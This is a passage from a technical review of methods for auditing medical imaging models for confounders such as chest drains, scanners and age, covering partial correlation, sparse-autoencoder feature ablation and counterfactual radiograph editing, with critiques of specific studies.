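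With five features and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three features pass. The fourth would have passed without the correction.

The way researchers divide their data can also produce differences by chance. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) made 30 comparisons between pretrained brain-MRI models and an untrained copy, testing how well a probe could predict sex, age and diagnosis. With one division into training and test patients, the pretrained models led by at least 0.05 in five comparisons. When Rahbar averaged the results over 50 divisions, they led by that much in only one comparison.

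Correcting for the number of tests does not remove confounding. The drain feature would remain significant after any correction, because its association with pneumothorax is real. A small p-value also does not mean that an association is strong. With 10,000 independent patients, a correlation of 0.02 is significant at the uncorrected threshold, so an audit should report the size of each partial correlation along with its p-value.

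### When adjustment does harm

Adjusting for a consequence of the disease is as harmful in a partial correlation as it is when matching patients. For example, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus. Suppose a feature responds to that shrinkage, and its correlation is 0.80 with shrinkage and 0.50 with the diagnosis. If the correlation between shrinkage and diagnosis is 0.60, adjusting for shrinkage reduces the feature's correlation with the diagnosis from 0.50 to 0.04.

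A chest drain is also a consequence of pneumothorax, but it is separate from the air beside the lung. If we split patients by whether they have a drain, each group still includes some with air and some without, so a feature that tracks pneumothorax can still distinguish them.

Poor measurement of the confounder causes the opposite error, making a feature that tracks only the confounder seem to track the disease. This can happen when an auditor splits patients by drain but some of the drain labels are wrong. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. Their correlation was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a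 much noisier measure, only reduced it to 0.33.

*Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives a formula for what remains. With R for correlations with the true confounder, and ρ for the reliability of its measurement (1 is perfect and 0 is pure noise),

r(f, d | measured a) = [r(f, d) − ρ × R(f, a) × R(d, a)] / [√(1 − ρR(f, a)²) × √(1 − ρR(d, a)²)]

Suppose a feature is associated with the diagnosis only because of a confounder. As in the age example, the confounder has true correlations of 0.60 with the feature and 0.50 with the diagnosis, so the correlation between the feature and the diagnosis is 0.30.

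| Reliability of the confounder's measurement | Correlation left after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.30 |

The right answer is 0 in every row. More data make the mistake worse, because even a small leftover correlation becomes statistically significant in a large sample. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 30,000 people, the false-positive rate was 25% at a reliability of 0.8 and 76% at a reliability of 0.4, instead of 5%.

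More accurate drain labels always leave a smaller spurious correlation if only the confounder's reliability changes. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives peaked at moderate reliability, but Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this peak to the assumption that the confounder and the predictor are equally unreliable.

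A patient's age in years is easy to record accurately, but it is an imperfect measure of how far the brain has aged. Two 75-year-olds can differ a great deal in brain aging, and adjusting for age in years won't remove that difference.

Adjusting for every available variable is not a solution either. Using simulated data, Sinha and Raamana (2025) report in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* that adjusting for an unsuitable variable can increase bias, and that even adjusting for a true confounder sometimes does. They recommend measuring the bias that remains after each set of adjustments.

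### GeoSAE: adjusting brain MRI features for age

In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) adjusted for age when they named features. They studied BrainIAC, a 12-layer foundation model pretrained on more than 85,000 brain MRI scans. Their main data were 13,218 scans of 1,974 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). They also used 1,266 scans of 690 people from a second cohort, the Australian Imaging Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL).

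Nerrise and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) per layer, each with 1,536 units and a top-k rule that keeps the 16 strongest activations. At layer 9, only 23 units in a standard SAE were ever active. The researchers added a penalty that pushes units to respond similarly to scans with similar embeddings. The penalty applies before the top-k rule discards the weaker activations, so it also trains units that would otherwise stay untrained. With the penalty, the number of active units rose to 161.

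For each feature, they calculated age-adjusted partial Spearman correlations with diagnosis, sex, APOE4 (a gene linked to the risk of Alzheimer's) and several other illnesses. They controlled the false discovery rate and labelled each feature by the variable with the strongest significant correlation. Of the 161 features, seven were Alzheimer's-related and 122 had no specific association. Of the 16 most frequently active features, five were Alzheimer's-related, six sex-related and five genetic.

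They then used the features to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline in memory or thinking, would develop Alzheimer's disease. Of 926 such people, 343 did.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and APOE4 | 0.643 |
| Full embedding, 768 numbers | 0.687 |
| 16 directions in which embeddings vary most | 0.734 |
| Standard top-k SAE, 16 features | 0.737 |
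| GeoSAE, 16 features | 0.746 |
| GeoSAE, seven Alzheimer's-related features | 0.720 |
| GeoSAE, 13 features for other illnesses | 0.507 |

Nerrise and colleagues conclude that the method separates Alzheimer's disease from other illnesses. The last two rows support this, but other results suggest that the features' names are less reliable. Removing the Alzheimer's-related features lowered the AUROC by only 0.017, so the remaining features predicted the disease almost as well. The paper calls the removed features "necessary", which seems too strong.

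The age adjustment also affects only the features' names, so the classifier receives the original activations, with any effect of age still in them. A feature with a partial correlation of 0.14 with the diagnosis and a correlation of 0.60 with age, as in the worked example, could well be named "Alzheimer's-related" under this rule.

The rule doesn't adjust for the scanner, although Nerrise and colleagues found that 11 to 29 features per layer were associated with the scanner's manufacturer, with a concentration in layers 10 to 12. If hospitals with one make of scanner enrolled more patients with Alzheimer's disease, a scanner feature could easily be labeled as a disease feature. Researchers could check this directly by testing whether any of the seven Alzheimer's-related features are also associated with the manufacturer, and by recalculating their partial correlations within each manufacturer's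 scans.

Rahbar's results suggest that scanner features are hard to avoid. He trained probes to identify which of six sites had produced a scan, and scored them on a scale where 0 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0.9 is an accuracy of about 92%. Probes on the deep layers of pretrained models scored around 0.9, but probes on an untrained copy did just as well, and probes on the raw image, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, scored 0.95. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the result. The site signal is in the scans themselves, so cleaner pretraining data may not remove it.

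Rahbar recommends repeating every probe on the raw input and on an untrained model, the control that researchers also used for BiomedParse's SAEs. The untrained-model control would also be useful for checking feature names. If an SAE trained on an untrained copy of BrainIAC also produced "Alzheimer's-related" features that predicted the disease equally well, the names would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

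Medication was the most prominent signal among the secondary variables. Of the 161 features, 26 were associated with memantine and 17 with donepezil, two drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Nerrise and colleagues point to the known effects of cholinesterase inhibitors on brain structure, but memantine isn't a cholinesterase inhibitor. A simpler explanation is that doctors prescribe both drugs to people with the disease, and memantine mostly at its later stages, so the features may respond to how advanced the disease is. Only seven features have an Alzheimer's-related name, so at least 19 of the 26 memantine features have a different name or none. The names therefore probably miss some features that are associated with the disease.

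Several figures differ within the paper, and some of the differences matter:

| Quantity | Figures given |
|---|---|
| AUROC for predicting Alzheimer's disease | 0.746, 0.749 and 0.731 |
| AUROC of the full embedding | 0.732 and 0.687 |
| Similarity of activations across cohorts | 0.97 and 0.98 |
| Share of healthy people in AIBL | 67.9% and 75% |
| Features named after Alzheimer's without age adjustment | "nearly every" and zero |

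The 0.749 is also the result after removing the 122 non-specific features, and the 0.731 comes from the comparison of layers. The two figures for healthy people probably differ because only one includes the 7.6% with memory complaints, since the groups add up to 100% only if that 7.6% is separate from the 67.9%. The difference between the two figures for the full embedding is more serious, because GeoSAE's advantage over it is about 0.06 with one and less than 0.02 with the other.

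The last row concerns the reason for adjusting. Before adjustment, nearly every feature may correlate with the diagnosis but even more strongly with age. Those features would then all look Alzheimer's-related if age were not an available name, and none would if it were. Both descriptions could be true because they follow different naming rules.

### What a second cohort can prove

Nerrise and colleagues applied the SAE trained on ADNI to AIBL without retraining it. They report a correlation of 0.97 between the features' activation strengths in the two cohorts, and take it as evidence of a stable biological signal. But the correlation shows only that the same features are strong in both cohorts, which could also be true of features for head position or image contrast.

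A second, more relevant result is that the features' age-adjusted correlations with the diagnosis also agreed across the cohorts (r = 0.89). This agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is evidence against a quirk found only in ADNI. It doesn't rule out a confounder that both cohorts share.

A second cohort is most useful when the confounder has a different relationship with the disease there. In any hospital where 75% of pneumothorax patients and 25% of other patients have drains, the drain feature will be active on 62.5% of pneumothorax images and 27.5% of other images, so its association with pneumothorax would replicate across such hospitals. In a hospital where 25% of pneumothorax patients and 75% of other patients had drains, the two figures would be reversed, showing that the feature tracks drains rather than pneumothorax.

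The AIBL participants in *Plasma transferrin and hemopexin are associated with altered Aβ uptake* were scanned with ADNI's MRI sequence. Nerrise and colleagues also prepared scans from both cohorts in the same way, including skull-stripping, which uses software to remove everything but the brain from the image. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) identifies this step as a source of shortcuts. The networks in that study had an AUROC of 0.73 on skull-stripped scans and 0.68 when each scan was reduced to two tones, which suggests that the networks relied largely on outlines. If the software trims a shrunken brain differently from a healthy one, the same false sign of disease could appear in both cohorts.

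The cohorts probably differ more in their scanners. *Norms for Automatic Estimation of Hippocampal Atrophy* reports that ADNI includes Philips, GE and Siemens machines at two field strengths, while *Local Brain-Age* describes 198 AIBL participants who were all scanned on one Siemens model. If the AIBL scans in the GeoSAE study were that uniform, the manufacturer couldn't explain a correlation with diagnosis in that cohort. The agreement with ADNI would then be decent evidence against a manufacturer effect, but not against an effect of skull-stripping or head movement.

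COVID-19 models can rely both on confounders specific to their training sources and on confounders that also appear in images from other hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on radiographs whose positive and negative cases came from different sources. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from confounders, because the networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the projection in the new images, which had the same difference in how patients were positioned. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

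Results from a second cohort are also more informative when broken down by scanner. Zafeiriou and colleagues applied their named prostate-cancer features to other slide collections. In tumour tissue, these features typically accounted for 38% to 45% of all feature activation. They accounted for 31% on scans from Hamamatsu machines, compared with 38% on two other scanners used for the same collection. The SAE reconstructed the Hamamatsu embeddings about as accurately as the others, so a general check of fit would have missed the difference.

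### Reading the model layer by layer

Researchers can also check where in the network a signal appears. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted artificial shortcuts in chest radiographs. Some were diffuse, such as faint noise over the whole image, and others were local, such as a small square. In each test, the shortcut matched the pneumothorax label perfectly. They trained one network on the altered images and another on clean ones, then attached a linear probe to each of several layers to predict the disease.

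Boland and colleagues measured each probe's confidence, which is how far its predicted probability lies from 0.5. In the earliest layers, probes were far more confident on the network trained with noise than on the clean one, while squares had a large effect only in later layers. They suggest that a network can detect noise with very little processing but has to assemble a square from simpler parts.

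Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MedCLIP, using real shortcuts. They attached 17 probes to its frozen image encoder, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. They trained the full set of probes once for pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, once for pneumothorax on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and once for an enlarged heart on PadChest.

On NIH-CXR14, confidence stayed low and stable until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues see this as consistent with a local shortcut that appears late. This pattern is weak evidence, though, because a pneumothorax is itself a local sign, so a probe that detected it properly should also become confident late. The measure also ignores direction.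 Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as a confidence of 0.4, so the curves can't show whether drains push the probe towards the right or wrong answer.

The unreliable drain labels are another problem. Three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected had wrong labels, but this doesn't give an error rate because they had picked out those images as unusual. However, the program that produced the labels marked a drain in 10,494 (46%) of the 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax, compared with 12.7% of Rueckel and colleagues' controls. The hospitals may differ, but many of the program's drain labels are probably false.

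On PadChest, Pedersen and colleagues split the images by scanner manufacturer. The pneumothorax probes' confidence jumped at block 3, as expected if the model relied on a diffuse shortcut such as scanner noise. However, images from one manufacturer, Imaging Dynamics, also have an "R" marker in the corner, which is a local shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues accept that the curves can't separate the two. The test data also contained only four pneumothorax cases from that manufacturer, so a single patient could shift the curve considerably.

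The training data give some support to the scanner explanation. About 0.6% of the Philips images showed a pneumothorax, compared with less than 0.1% of those from Imaging Dynamics, so the scanner carried information about the label. The rates of an enlarged heart were nearly equal, at 9.3% and 8.7%, and the curves for that condition showed no sign of a shortcut. An auditor could also paint over the marker in every image and retrain the probes. If the early jump remained, the marker couldn't be its cause.

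A feature's depth in the network is only a rough guide to which kind of confounder it responds to. In one of Rahbar's two cohorts, the site score rose from about 0.7 in the first stage of the network to 0.95 in the last, and in GeoSAE the scanner features were concentrated in the final layers. Neither result contradicts Boland and colleagues, because a signal present in early layers can persist or grow stronger in later ones. But an auditor can't assume that a feature from a deep layer is free of scanner effects. It is safer to train separate probes for the scanner and the disease at every layer and test the disease probe separately on each scanner's images.

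## Testing whether the model's output depends on the feature

A feature can track chest drains perfectly without affecting the diagnosis. In the toy model, the embedding (2, 11) contains a drain of strength 10 and air of strength 5. Suppose a classifier's pneumothorax score is a weighted sum of the embedding's two values, with fixed weights. The table gives the scores of two such classifiers before and after removing each signal from the embedding.

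| Classifier's weights | Original score | Drain removed | Air removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 11 | 3 | 8 |

Both classifiers receive the same embedding, so every test of association gives the same result for both, even though only the second relies on the drain. In general, if a linear classifier has weights r, removing a feature with activation z and direction w changes the score by −z(r · w), so a feature whose direction is at right angles to r has no effect on the score, however strongly it activates.

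Many published features have been tested only for association. *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports SAE features for surgical ink, blur, red stain and sectioning artefacts, identified from the images that activated them most. The model encodes these things, but a diagnosis based on its embeddings might not rely on any of them.

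### Ablating one feature

The simplest test of reliance sets one feature to zero. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe a procedure that works for any model with an SAE attached. They encode the activations x, change the chosen feature, and decode the result to get x̂′. They then add back the part of x that the SAE had failed to rebuild:

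x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂)

The last term prevents the SAE's reconstruction error from changing the output, so setting a feature to zero subtracts only that feature's contribution, zw. Stevens and colleagues used this method to show that changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species.

If ablating a feature lowers the pneumothorax score, the output depends on that feature, at least for the images tested. The drop doesn't confirm that the feature is correctly named, because ablating a feature that combines drains and air would also lower the score. Repeating the ablation on images from patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax helps distinguish this from a feature for pneumothorax alone. If their scores fall as well, something other than the disease was raising them.

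The most basic explanation for a null result is that the feature was never active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this outside medicine, in a small artificial network with known signals. The network compressed 32 signals into eight numbers and kept 22 of the signals. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one, and matched each of the 22 signals to the unit with the most similar decoder column. Ablating the matched unit had no effect for 17 of the 22 signals in the poor SAE and for 2 in the good one. In all 17 cases, ablation had nothing to remove because the unit was already at zero on all 500 inputs that contained the signal.

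Most of the 17 features were bad matches to begin with, because only about 11% of the poor SAE's matches were above the usual similarity threshold of 0.90. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the 17 as having passed that threshold. In a second, fully repeatable run that counted only matches above the threshold, the figures were 3 of 18 for the poor SAE and 2 of 22 for the good one. Bal also tested a published SAE for the language model GPT-2, where one of seven matched units was inactive. Seven units are too few to estimate a rate, and none of these rates should be expected to carry over to medical models.

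In the good SAE, two units failed even though their similarities were almost perfect, at 0.9997 and 0.9998. The toy model shows how this can happen. Its drains and surgical clips have exactly opposite directions, so an SAE could learn a single unit pointing toward drains, and a matching program that ignores plus and minus signs would call it a perfect match for both. But ReLU sets the unit to zero whenever clips are present, so ablating it on those images does nothing. Steering the same unit with a negative value would still add clips to the embedding. Bal saw this with both inactive units, where steering changed the target output 203 and 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a unit on real images.

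An auditor can rule out this explanation with little effort by counting how often the unit is active when the finding is present. This check matters most for features that a program has named from their decoder columns alone.

Redundancy is harder to rule out. Suppose two features both respond to drains, and the model calculates the probability of pneumothorax from a score that starts at −1 and rises by 3 for each active drain feature. With both active, the score is 5 and the probability is 99%. Removing either one leaves a probability of 88%, so the diagnosis stays the same. Removing both lowers it to 27%. An auditor who tested the features one at a time and looked only at the diagnosis would conclude that drains don't affect it. Recording the score would reveal the dependence here, but not in a model whose later layers need only one of the two features.

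The result also belongs to one particular SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a test of whether an ablation in an image encoder has the same effect with a second SAE, trained on the same layer from a different random start. With δ for the change in the output after the first ablation and δ′ for the change after ablating the matching feature, the error is

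‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

and the match passes if this is no more than 0.25. An effect in the same direction but half as large just passes. The test also tries combinations of several features from the second SAE, because it may have split the original feature.

### Ablating a group: Mammo-SAE

Removing a group of features at once avoids much of the redundancy problem. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) did this with Mammo-CLIP, a model pretrained on mammograms and their reports. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, which has about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, labeled for masses and suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer). Nakka trained one SAE with 16,384 units on the last layer of a version of the model fine-tuned to detect calcifications, and used it for both calcifications and masses. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions of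 them lowered the AUROC by less than 2%.

To select units, Nakka averaged each unit's activation over every position in every image with the finding, did the same for images without it, and ranked the units separately for each class. One intervention set all units to zero except the top ones from the two lists, and the other set only those top units to zero. Keeping about 10 units restored nearly the full AUROC in several tests, and removing more than 10 made it drop sharply.

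Keeping only 10 units shows that they are sufficient, but the other units may contain the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* reports a similar result for CT and MRI, where 10 features recovered up to 87.8% of the full embedding's performance. The collapse in AUROC after removing the top units is better evidence that the classifier relies on them, since it shows that the remaining units weren't enough to maintain its performance.

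The main confounder in Nakka's study is the image background. Some of the top units respond to areas unrelated to the finding. Unit 15699, for example, is among the 10 most active units for calcifications, but it responds to a background region and is just as persistently active in images without calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding features.

The experiments don't quite establish whether the model's output depends on unit 15699. Ranking units by their average activation favours units that are active in every image, whether or not they help distinguish the classes. The interventions also removed unit 15699 together with units for real findings, so they don't isolate its effect. If it adds roughly the same amount to every score, removing it would leave the AUROC unchanged. Ablating unit 15699 alone would be an easy way to test its effect.

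The evidence on location is mixed too. Nakka writes that 7 of the top 10 units for calcifications were strongly active inside the marked areas, while the units for masses matched their areas only weakly. But the paper's table of localisation scores for the fine-tuned models shows the opposite order, with the top 10 units averaging 0.17 for masses and 0.11 for calcifications. The scores for the pretrained model without fine-tuning are much lower, at about 0.03 for both. Nakka takes this to mean that the pretrained model often relies on irrelevant background. Another possible explanation is that an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model fits the pretrained one less well.

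### Comparing with random groups

Setting many active units to zero can produce an embedding unlike that of any real image, and a classifier may do badly on it for that reason alone. A large drop in performance after a group ablation might therefore have little to do with which features the auditor chose. Very strong steering has the same problem, as some of MAIRA-2's reports suggest. Nakka's results are especially open to this explanation because the ablated groups consist of the units with the highest average activation, and the paper reports no comparison with other groups.

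Ablating random groups of the same size, whose units are about as active as the chosen ones, tests whether the effect is specific to the chosen units. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used this control in language models. In one task, ablating nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active random groups of nine left it at 93.6% on average. The researchers also added back the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, so imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain the difference.

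In a medical audit, an auditor could compare the drain features with 99 random groups of features. If removing the drain features lowers the pneumothorax score more than removing any of the random groups, the chance of such a result with an arbitrary group is about 1 in 100. If the drop ranks near the middle, it isn't evidence that the model depends on drains in particular. The random groups should exclude other features that correlate with drains, because including them would make a real effect look ordinary.

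Auditors can also reduce the damage by replacing the feature's activation with a more natural value than zero. For a drain feature, the obvious choice is its average activation in patients without drains. Zero may be close to that average for a rare, specific feature, but not for one that responds to something in every image, such as the outline of the lungs.

### EXPOSE: masking scanner features in prostate cancer

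The most detailed medical test of removing confounder features so far comes from Hamburg. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) scanned 8,141 small, round tissue samples from men who had had their prostate removed. They scanned each sample on two machines, an Aperio (ScanA) and a 3DHistech (ScanB), and aligned the two images. Both images show the same stained tissue from the same patient, so any consistent difference between them must come from the scanning, which few data sets can isolate this well.

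The researchers computed embeddings of 768 numbers with H0-mini, a pathology foundation model, and trained an SAE with 3,840 units on them. They averaged each unit's activation over a sample and trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart. Units with large positive weights indicate ScanB, and those with large negative weights indicate ScanA. They then set the units with the highest positive weights to zero and trained a second linear classifier, on ScanA images only, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

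They also tried masking the units with the most negative weights, or those with the largest weights of either sign. Masking units with positive weights gave the most consistent results on validation data, but the improvements were small. With 256 units masked, the AUROC (times 100) rose from 71.45 to 71.59 on ScanA and from 70.97 to 71.30 on ScanB.

The final test also included four sets of images not used in any of the training. The table gives the AUROC times 100, averaged over five runs.

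| Test set | Difference from the training images | Original embeddings | SAE, nothing masked | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA | None | 68.20 | 69.20 | 69.39 | 69.23 |
| ScanB | Other scanner | 68.58 | 69.44 | 69.75 | 69.13 |
| ScanA.spot | Another part of the prostate | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| ScanA.thin | Thinner slices | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
| ScanA.thick | Thicker slices | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
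| ScanA.long | Much longer staining | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |
| Average of ScanA and ScanB | | 68.39 | 69.32 | 69.57 | 69.18 |
| Average of the four unseen sets | | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

On the two familiar sets, the average rose from 68.39 to 69.57 with 256 units masked. Using the SAE accounted for 0.93 points of that gain, and masking added only 0.25, which is less than the typical variation between runs. On the unseen sets, the average rose from 61.42 to 62.16, but only after the researchers masked 3,500 of the 3,840 units. On thin slices, the SAE lowered the score by 2.70 points, and masking recovered less than a third of the loss.

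These gains probably have little to do with scanners. The classifier trained on ScanA did slightly better on ScanB than on ScanA even with the original embeddings, so changing the scanner had not visibly hurt performance. All four unseen sets came from the same make of scanner as the training images. The largest gain, 2.36 points, was on tissue from another part of the prostate, with the same scanner, stain and thickness.

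As more units were masked, the average on the unseen sets hardly changed at first, fell to 60.20 with 1,024 units masked, and then rose. This suggests that the harm did not come from a few units carrying information about the scanner, since masking those few should then have been enough. One explanation is that the scanner affects most units a little. The images partly support this, since many of the units that best distinguished the scanners responded to the same tissue in both versions of an image, only with different strength. Masking such a unit removes information about both the tissue and the scanner.

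A simpler explanation for the gain is that a classifier with 340 inputs overfits less than one with 3,840. Masking inputs at random would test this, but Witte and colleagues report that test only for their robustness index, not for relapse prediction. They also seem to have chosen to mask 3,500 inputs because that scored best of 13 settings on these same unseen images, which would make the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

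The masking order is also a problem because it starts with the units that most strongly indicate ScanB, leaving the 340 units with the lowest weights. Unless very few weights were negative, these are the strongest indicators of ScanA, so the final classifier kept much of the scanner information. It did best on other images from ScanA's make of scanner. Keeping the 340 units with the weakest link to either scanner instead gave a much lower validation score on ScanA (68.81 rather than 71.44), although some of those units may have been inactive.

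Witte and colleagues also measured robustness without using a classifier. Their Domain Robustness Index is a variant of the index that Kömen and colleagues used for pathology models. For each image, it looks at the 20 images with the most similar embeddings. With ȳ for the share of these neighbours that have the same outcome, d̄ for the share from the same domain (here, the same scanner or preparation), and n_y and n_d for the numbers of possible outcomes and domains,

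index = (ȳ − 1/n_y) / (1/n_y) − (d̄ − 1/n_d) / (1/n_d)

Suppose there are two outcomes and two scanners, and 60% of an image's neighbours share its outcome while 90% share its scanner. The index is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If masking reduces the 90% to 70%, the index rises to −0.2, even though the outcomes are no better separated. In the actual experiment, the index rose steadily as the researchers masked more scanner units, whereas masking random units changed it little until they had masked about 1,000. This is good evidence that the ranking found units that carry scanner information.

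The index has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that all outcomes are equally common. If 80% of the patients had no relapse, randomly chosen neighbours would share the outcome 68% of the time, and the first term would be 0.36 even for an embedding that contained no information about relapse. Second, the paper gives the range as −1 to 1, but the second term alone can reach 5 with six domains, so scores from different collections aren't comparable.

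Witte and colleagues retrained the classifier after masking, so their experiment doesn't test whether an existing classifier relied on the masked units. The scanner also couldn't have been a shortcut in the usual sense, because every training image came from the same one. To test for reliance, an auditor would train the classifier on data in which scanner and disease are correlated, then mask the scanner units without retraining.

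### Covering part of the image

Every test so far depends on the SAE having found the right features, but editing the image does not. Removing a drain from the picture changes all of the model's internal signals for drains at once, so the auditor doesn't need to know how many signals there are.

The easiest way to edit out a site marker or a drain with a known position is to cover it. A change in the score suggests that the model depended on something in that area, but the patch itself may have caused the change, since real radiographs don't contain black rectangles. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) has a good control for this. On 452 radiographs, the researchers blacked out the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding. For comparison, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size at the mirrored position on the other side of the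 chest, and another in a distant corner. The same controls would suit a lead letter in the corner of a radiograph.

If covering the marker doesn't change the model's output, the model didn't need that marker on those images. It may still identify the hospital from the scanner's noise, which a small patch can't cover. Covering a drain is less informative than covering a marker because the patch also hides any air beside the drain.

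### Counterfactual radiographs

A generative model can make a subtler edit by producing the same patient's radiograph with one thing changed. An early example is DiffChest, which Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) trained on 515,704 chest radiographs and presented in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*. It has an encoder that turns a radiograph into 512 numbers, a generator that turns them back into an image, and a linear classifier that predicts diseases from the same numbers. To explain the classifier's predictions of a disease, they shifted a healthy patient's numbers in the direction that raised its score for that disease, then generated a new image from the shifted numbers.

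The new images often showed confounders as well as the disease. A radiologist with 12 years of experience found drainage tubes, catheters, device wires and sternotomy wires in them. Three radiologists then looked for these confounders in real radiographs, checking 303 for signs of treatment. They found such signs in 82% of the images labelled with heart insufficiency, 42% of those with pleural effusion and 17% of those with pneumothorax. They agreed closely about most of the treatment-related confounders but less closely about related diseases, such as congestion in a patient with an enlarged heart.

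The synthetic images are suggestive because they show what the classifier's own direction looks like. But the drain and the disease changed together, so the images don't show how much the drain alone raises the score. The generator may also have added the drain by association. The second study confirmed that the confounders appear in real radiographs of sick patients, but it didn't check how common they are in similar patients without the disease. DiffChest is best seen as a way to find candidates for the list of confounders.

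Readers can draw similar conclusions from such images without being told what to look for. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), one radiologist believed that a classifier was using the chest tube to predict pneumothorax. In another case, lowering the score for a mass made an implanted port shrink in the image, revealing that the classifier was classifying the port as a mass.

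Later studies specify the edit in advance and measure how the output changes. The clearest demonstration tests projection instead of drains. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten sets of classifiers for pleural effusion on data with an increasingly strong artificial link between projection and disease. At the strongest level, 81% of the images taken from back to front showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of those taken from front to back. They then generated a version of each test image in the other projection. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% without the artificial link to 47% with the strongest one. The AUROC on the original images, which had the same bias, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and so did not reveal this dependence on projection.

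Some of the changes in that 11% may reflect a weak link already in the data, and others may come from edits that accidentally altered the effusion. An auditor should therefore compare the result with one from a classifier known to be free of the shortcut, or with the effect of equally large edits that shouldn't affect the output. Xing and colleagues used flips, small shifts and colour changes as controls, which are easy to make but don't reproduce the generator's artefacts.

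Chest drains are harder to edit than the X-ray projection. When Xing and colleagues removed or added devices in images from a Brazilian collection, a separate device classifier labeled only 73% of the edited images as intended. If a model's pneumothorax score doesn't change after a drain is removed, the drain may still be partly visible.

In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) removed devices from CheXpert radiographs by changing a caption from "with lots of medical devices" to "without medical devices". Their classifier's predictions for devices changed by 0.845 on average, so most of the edits evidently worked. They also show why the classifier under audit shouldn't guide the edit. In their example, an edit guided by a biased classifier was supposed to remove an effusion but left the diseased area unchanged. The classifier still classified the edited image as healthy, because it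 associated the disease with a device. The paper doesn't report how much the effusion score changes when only the devices are removed, which is the number an auditor needs.

Researchers can also add a disease to an image and check whether the model reports others. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this with four published models. Adding one finding to a normal radiograph raised the predictions for all the other findings they tested. For example, adding a lung mass raised the other predictions of one model, Ark+, by 20 to 58 percentile points. Two readers judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but the edits often added an enlarged heart that wasn't requested. It appeared in 35–50% of the images, depending on the requested finding, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore have been correct. The rise in predictions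 for a hernia, which has no obvious connection to the other findings, is more convincing evidence of an error.

Newer image editors confine the change to one region. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) reports that 93.4% of its pneumothorax removals and 94.0% of its pneumothorax additions were valid. In a blinded comparison across six findings, readers accepted 93.3% of its edits and 82.1% of those from RadEdit, an older editor. With such an editor, an auditor could remove the air from an image and leave the chest drain in place. If the model's pneumothorax score stayed high, the drain would be the most likely cause, although a trace of air might remain.

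Image edits show what a model relies on, but not which internal feature is responsible. An auditor can test whether the drain feature is responsible by removing the drain from the image, then setting the feature back to the activation it had on the original image. In the toy example, the second classifier's score falls from 11 to 3 when the drain is removed and returns to 11 when the feature is restored. If a real model's score recovered only partly, other features would account for the rest of the drain's effect.

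## A complete audit and repair: chest drains in pneumothorax detection

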